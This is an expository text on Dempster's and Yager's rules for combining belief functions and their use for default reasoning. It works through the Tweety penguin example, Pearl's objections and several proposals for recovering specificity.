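In experiments, neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's is better on every measure. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) tests them on occupancy grids, maps that record whether each small cell of a space is occupied or free. In simulation, Yager's rule made boundaries 24% to 31% less sharp than Dempster's did, because conflicting evidence left the cells along them uncertain. It classified 0.025% more cells correctly but had a worse Brier score, a measure of error in the probabilities. On real laboratory data, it classified cells more accurately than Dempster's rule in some configurations.

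Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, argues for Yager's rule because it is more numerically stable. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − K, which makes the gradients used to train a network grow without limit as K approaches 1, while Yager's rule keeps them bounded. However, Dempster's rule with a minimum imposed on 1 − K was better at detecting images unlike the training data.

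Accuracy alone is a weak test of such rules. Tammet and colleagues show that rules can lead to the same yes-or-no decisions while assigning very different probabilities. In the two-witness example, every rule in the first table assigns more belief to a than to b, so someone who only had to name the likelier answer would choose a under any of them. The choice of rule matters when an action requires a certain degree of belief. Someone who acts only if belief in a is at least 0.6 would act under Dempster's rule, the priority rule and Cattaneo's rule, but not under Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, Smets's rule or equal averaging.

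## Using withdrawn beliefs to represent default rules

Because everyday reasoning relies on default rules, Yager sees a use for withdrawn bounds, which critics of Dempster's rule usually treat as a defect. A default rule is a general statement, such as "birds fly", that people apply until they learn something to the contrary. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and gives up that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

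### Certain facts and typical values

Yager writes "the answer is typically in B" as a mass function with most of its mass on B and the rest on the frame:

m(B) = α, m(X) = 1 − α, with α close to 1.

The mass on X covers the exceptional cases, in which the answer could be anything.

Suppose a train typically leaves from platform 1 or 2 of a station with four platforms, and α is 0.95. We then learn for certain that today it leaves from platform 2 or 3. The two sets overlap, so K is 0. The combination puts 0.95 on {2} and 0.05 on {2, 3}, so we can expect the train at platform 2.

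If we learn instead that it leaves from platform 3 or 4, the sets are disjoint and K is 0.95. Only the 0.05 on the frame survives, and it moves to {3, 4} and becomes 1 after rescaling. Belief in "1 or 2" drops from 0.95 to 0, and the plausibility of platform 3 rises from 0.05 to 1. We want these very large withdrawals here, because the default was what we expected without further information, and a certain fact has now overruled it.

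The result is the same for every α below 1. At α = 1 the conflict would be total and Dempster's rule would be undefined. Even a tiny mass on X is therefore enough to make the statement a default instead of a premise. Normalization is also essential, because Yager's own combination rule would leave "1 or 2" highly plausible after we had ruled it out.

### Two conflicting defaults

Suppose two defaults, "typically A" with strength α = 0.99 and "typically B" with strength β = 0.9. If A and B overlap, their intersection gets a mass of 0.891, which Yager reads as a slightly weaker default. If they are disjoint, K is 0.891, and dividing the other products by 1 − K = 0.109 gives about 0.908 to A, 0.083 to B and 0.009 to X. Yager's paper prints the rounder figures 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

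The stronger default prevails. In systems of logic, someone has to specify which of two conflicting defaults takes priority, and Yager lets the strengths decide this instead. The ratio of the two beliefs is

Bel(A) / Bel(B) = [α / (1 − α)] / [β / (1 − β)],

which is 99/9 = 11 in this example. Raising α from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the ratio to 111.

Equal strengths produce a tie, so at 0.95 each, A and B both get a belief of 0.487. Yager suggests not giving high strengths to two conflicting defaults of equal priority. At 0.5 each, A, B and X all get 1/3, so the interval for A is [1/3, 2/3], which shows much more uncertainty.

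### Tweety the penguin

Let "birds fly" have strength 0.99 and "penguins do not fly" strength 0.9. Tweety is a penguin and therefore a bird, so both defaults apply. The calculation above gives a belief of 0.908 that Tweety flies and 0.083 that it does not. But people expect the more specific default to override the more general one, a requirement called specificity. Under this requirement, the belief that Tweety does not fly should be 0.9.

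An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an island has 10,000 birds, including 100 penguins, and 90 of the penguins and 10 of the other birds cannot fly. Then 99% of the birds fly and 90% of the penguins do not, as the defaults state. A penguin picked at random can fly with probability 0.1, but Dempster's rule gives the interval [0.908, 0.917] for that probability.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats the defaults as independent. On the island, 90 of the 100 exceptions to "birds fly" are penguins. Learning that Tweety is a penguin is therefore strong evidence that Tweety is one of the exceptions, and the strength of 0.99 no longer applies.

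Making the specific default stronger only partly solves the problem. The 1990 paper *Default Reasoning and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets and Hsia, 2013) uses a belief of 0.9 that birds fly and 0.95 that penguins don't. Dempster's rule then gives 0.31 to flying, 0.66 to not flying and 0.03 to the frame. Not flying has more belief than flying, but the information that penguins are birds has still reduced that belief from 0.95 to 0.66.

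### Pearl's criticism

Expert systems based on belief functions usually encode "if A, then B" by assigning the strength of the default to "not-A or B" and the rest to the frame. Pearl objects to this encoding and calls belief-function theory a "randomized monotonic logic", because it assigns probabilities to ordinary logical statements. The theory has no direct way to express that a claim holds within a certain context, whereas a conditional probability, such as that of flying given "penguin", does express this.

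Pearl objects that the calculation in the penguin example never uses the fact that penguins are birds. Once we know that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, the result depends only on the strengths of the two defaults about flying, so it would be the same if birds were a kind of penguin.

The encoding also allows backward inferences. The 1990 paper *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic* (Wilson, 2013) gives the example "typically, males don't have long beards". This is a reasonable default, but we should not infer from it that someone with a long beard is female. The encoding supports that inference as strongly as it supports the default. Similarly, if we know only that Tweety is a bird, the two defaults about flying give a belief of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 that Tweety is not a penguin.

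Pearl's third example concerns reasoning by cases. Suppose B follows from A with strength 0.9 and from not-A with strength 0.7. Pearl's sandwich principle requires belief in B to be at least 0.7, but Dempster's rule gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Dividing a case into subcases can lower the result much further. In one of Pearl's examples, replacing a single default with four subgroup defaults reduces a belief from 0.63 to 0.0575.

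Wilson defends the 0.63 as the probability that we can prove B. If only the default for A works, B might still be false when A is false, so we can be sure of B only when both defaults work. This is correct if A might be false in exactly the cases where only the default for A works. If we know that A is independent of which default works, the probability of B is at least 0.7, so 0.63 is a needlessly low bound.

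The conflict K is 0 in both the backward inferences and the reasoning by cases, so a different way of normalizing would not help.

### Ginsberg's metarule and Deutsch-McLeish's model

Belief functions were used to represent defaults before this dispute. *Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Ginsberg, 1984) proposed labelling the links in semantic nets, which are networks of concepts, with probability ranges and combining these ranges. *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Deutsch-McLeish, 2013), a paper from 1990, describes one of Ginsberg's metarules, or rules about using rules. It forbids applying a default to a set when a corresponding default applies to a subset. For Tweety, this leaves only the penguin default, so the belief that Tweety does not fly is 0.9 and the interval for flying is [0, 0.1].

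The metarule gives the expected answer by keeping the bird default out of the combination. Pearl doubts that a theory that needs such additions adequately explains the reasoning. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning via Possibility Theory*, Yager (2013) also uses a separate metarule, but in a different formalism. It applies defaults with more conditions first, so "a living person who is shot with a loaded gun typically dies" takes priority over "a living person typically stays alive".

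Deutsch-McLeish agrees that the standard calculation combines dependent evidence, but blames the way it sets up the problem. Its frame contains only "flies" and "does not fly", although one default is about birds in general and the other about penguins. Deutsch-McLeish's frame has four members: flying penguins, non-flying penguins, other flying birds and other non-flying birds. The bird default puts 0.99 on the two flying groups. The penguin default puts 0.9 on everything except flying penguins. These sets overlap, so K is 0 and the combined masses are:

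- 0.891 on {other flying birds}
- 0.099 on {flying penguins, other flying birds}
- 0.009 on everything except flying penguins
- 0.001 on the whole frame.

Belief that a bird flies is still 0.99. The belief interval for flying penguins is [0, 0.1], or [0, ε₁] in the paper's notation, where ε₁ is the mass that the penguin default leaves on the frame. Deutsch-McLeish then adds evidence of strength 0.2 that penguins fly. The conflict K becomes 0.18, and belief in flying penguins rises to 0.02/0.82 ≈ 0.024.

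This removes the conflict but doesn't tell us whether Tweety flies. The plausibility of non-flying penguins is only 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01, lower than the 0.1 for flying ones. If we condition on Tweety being a penguin, the 0.891 on other flying birds becomes conflict and belief in flying is again 0.908. Deutsch-McLeish acknowledges this but rejects conditioning here because statistics about birds in general imply nothing about how often penguins fly. That objection is sound, but it means the combined mass function can't be used in the ordinary way for a bird we know to be a penguin.

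For conflicting defaults in general, Deutsch-McLeish proposes a second method, which changes the normalizing factor. It combines the defaults twice. With the strengths from the penguin example, it works as follows:

1. Pair each kind of evidence with each outcome. The bird default puts 0.99 on "bird, flies", and the penguin default puts 0.9 on everything except "penguin, flies".
2. Combine these without conflict. Belief in "bird, flies" is 0.99. Only the 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on the whole frame is compatible with "penguin, flies", so belief against it is 0.999.
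3. Treat 0.99 as support for flying and 0.999 as support for not flying, and combine them by Dempster's rule.

The result is 0.090 for flying and 0.909 for not flying. In general, if the default for an outcome leaves ε₁ on the frame and the default against it leaves ε₂, belief in the outcome is

ε₂(1 − ε₁) / (1 + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂).

Not flying now has more support than flying, but the method has not used the fact that penguins are birds. The support of 0.999 is higher than the strength of either default because step 2 counts the bird default as evidence against "penguin, flies". The default with the negative conclusion gains this advantage whether or not it is the more specific one. If we describe the outcome as "flightless", the penguin default becomes the positive one and the bird default the negative one. The same three steps then give 0.990 to flying and 0.009 to being flightless. Rewording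 the outcome reverses the answer, so the method does not recover specificity.

### Three ways to recover specificity

Wilson changes the independence assumption. Dempster's rule is equivalent to assuming that the penguin default has a 0.9 chance of holding if the bird default fails. Wilson assumes instead that it has a 0.9 chance of holding overall, because learning the more general default should not weaken it. The bird default has a 0.99 chance of holding only if the penguin default fails. Since the two cannot both hold for Tweety, this determines the probabilities:

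| Case | Dempster's rule | Wilson's assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only "penguins do not fly" holds | 0.083 | 0.9 |
| Only "birds fly" holds | 0.908 | 0.099 |
| Neither holds | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Belief in not flying is 0.9, as it should be, and the interval for flying is [0.099, 0.1], which includes the island's 10%. The priority rule that Yager discusses gives the same masses when the penguin default has priority. The method represents this priority correctly, but the reasoner has to supply it from the knowledge that penguins are birds.

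Wilson also shows that the missing specificity is a problem beyond belief functions. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, a standard formal system, a default applies as long as a stated condition is consistent with what the reasoner accepts. Conflicting defaults can lead to alternative sets of conclusions, called extensions. For example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In one extension, Nixon is a pacifist, and in another he is not.

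With Dempster's independence assumptions, Wilson lets the strengths of the defaults approach 1. If the Quaker default's strength approaches 1 much faster than the Republican default's, belief that Nixon is a pacifist also approaches 1; in the reverse case, it approaches 0. Wilson proves that the resulting sets of conclusions are exactly Reiter's extensions when each default requires only that its own conclusion be consistent. For Tweety, this gives one extension that includes flying and one that doesn't, and Wilson's changed assumption leaves only the second.

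Smets and Hsia keep Dempster's rule and add statements about typicality. A typical bird certainly flies, and a bird is typical with mass 0.9. A typical penguin certainly does not fly, and a penguin is typical with mass 0.95. They also state that every penguin is an atypical bird. When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the mass of 0.9 on "typical bird" conflicts with this last statement, so normalization removes that mass. This is Yager's case of a certain fact overruling a default. Only the penguin default then applies, so the belief that Tweety does not fly is 0.95.

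The method needs a similar statement for each kind of exception. Smets and Hsia imagine super-penguins that usually fly, and have to declare them atypical penguins. Typicality also allows backward inferences. Before we know anything about Tweety, the 0.9 on "typical bird" already gives a belief of 0.9 that Tweety is not a penguin. Smets and Hsia concede that this might be a reason to reject the formulation. They offer a second version that blocks such inferences by adding variables for what the reasoner has learned.

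In their 1995 paper *Belief functions and default reasoning*, Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (2013) derive the priority from the defaults themselves. They encode each default as "not-A or B", the form that Pearl criticized, and leave an infinitesimal mass on the frame. They then combine the defaults by Dempster's rule and require that every default still hold afterwards. For example, given only that something is a penguin, belief that it does not fly must approach 1. Each infinitesimal should be as large as this requirement allows.

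Let the infinitesimals be ε_b for "birds fly", ε_p for "penguins do not fly" and ε_s for "penguins are birds". The plausibility of a possible case is roughly the product of the infinitesimals for the defaults it violates:

- A penguin that is a bird and does not fly has plausibility ε_b.
- A penguin that is a bird and flies has plausibility ε_p.
- A penguin that is not a bird and does not fly has plausibility ε_s.

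For "penguins do not fly" to hold, the larger of ε_b and ε_s must be far greater than ε_p. For "penguins are birds" to hold, the larger of ε_b and ε_p must be far greater than ε_s. Both conditions hold only if ε_b is far greater than the other two, so the bird default must be much weaker than the penguin default. This answers Pearl's complaint about the unused fact. Without "penguins are birds", a penguin could be a non-flying non-bird that violates no default, and no priority would follow.

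The strengths now represent priorities rather than frequencies. On the island, exceptions are ten times as common among penguins as among birds in general, yet the penguin default is stronger. The method still treats defaults as independent sources. If ecologists are typically pacifists too, it implies that a Republican who is both a Quaker and an ecologist is a pacifist, because two defaults for pacifism outweigh one against it. Benferhat and colleagues find this questionable because the case looks ambiguous.

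### Nonmonotonicity without specificity

Yager proves that Dempster's rule can withdraw bounds when reports conflict, and the train example shows that this can be useful. But a good logic of defaults also has to determine which default to give up, and in the Tweety example Dempster's rule weakens the wrong one. The methods that recover specificity use extra information about how the defaults are related. Those of Smets and Hsia and of Benferhat and colleagues do so without changing Dempster's rule.

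Conditional probability has the opposite strength and weakness. If 99% of birds but only 10% of penguins fly, the probability that a penguin flies is 0.1, regardless of the figure for birds. But the 99% figure alone implies nothing about red birds, which might all be flightless. According to Benferhat and colleagues, this is why Ernest Adams's logic, in which defaults are conditional probabilities close to 1, does not support the conclusion that red birds fly.

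Dempster's rule easily yields the conclusion that red birds fly. No default involves colour, so belief that a red bird flies is 0.99. Under the rule, each default keeps its full strength in every special case until something contradicts it. This is right for red birds, but it gives "birds fly" too much strength for penguins.

Cohen (2013) revises assumptions in a separate layer above Dempster's rule. The system was designed for interpreting aerial photographs. Strong disagreement between lines of evidence prompts a review of the assumptions behind them, such as whether a source is reliable or independent of others. Cohen measures disagreement as twice the smaller of the beliefs in a hypothesis and its negation. For Tweety that is only 2 × 0.083 = 0.17, although K is 0.891, because the measure uses beliefs after normalization. Relying on this measure might therefore never prompt a review of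 whether "birds fly" applies to penguins.
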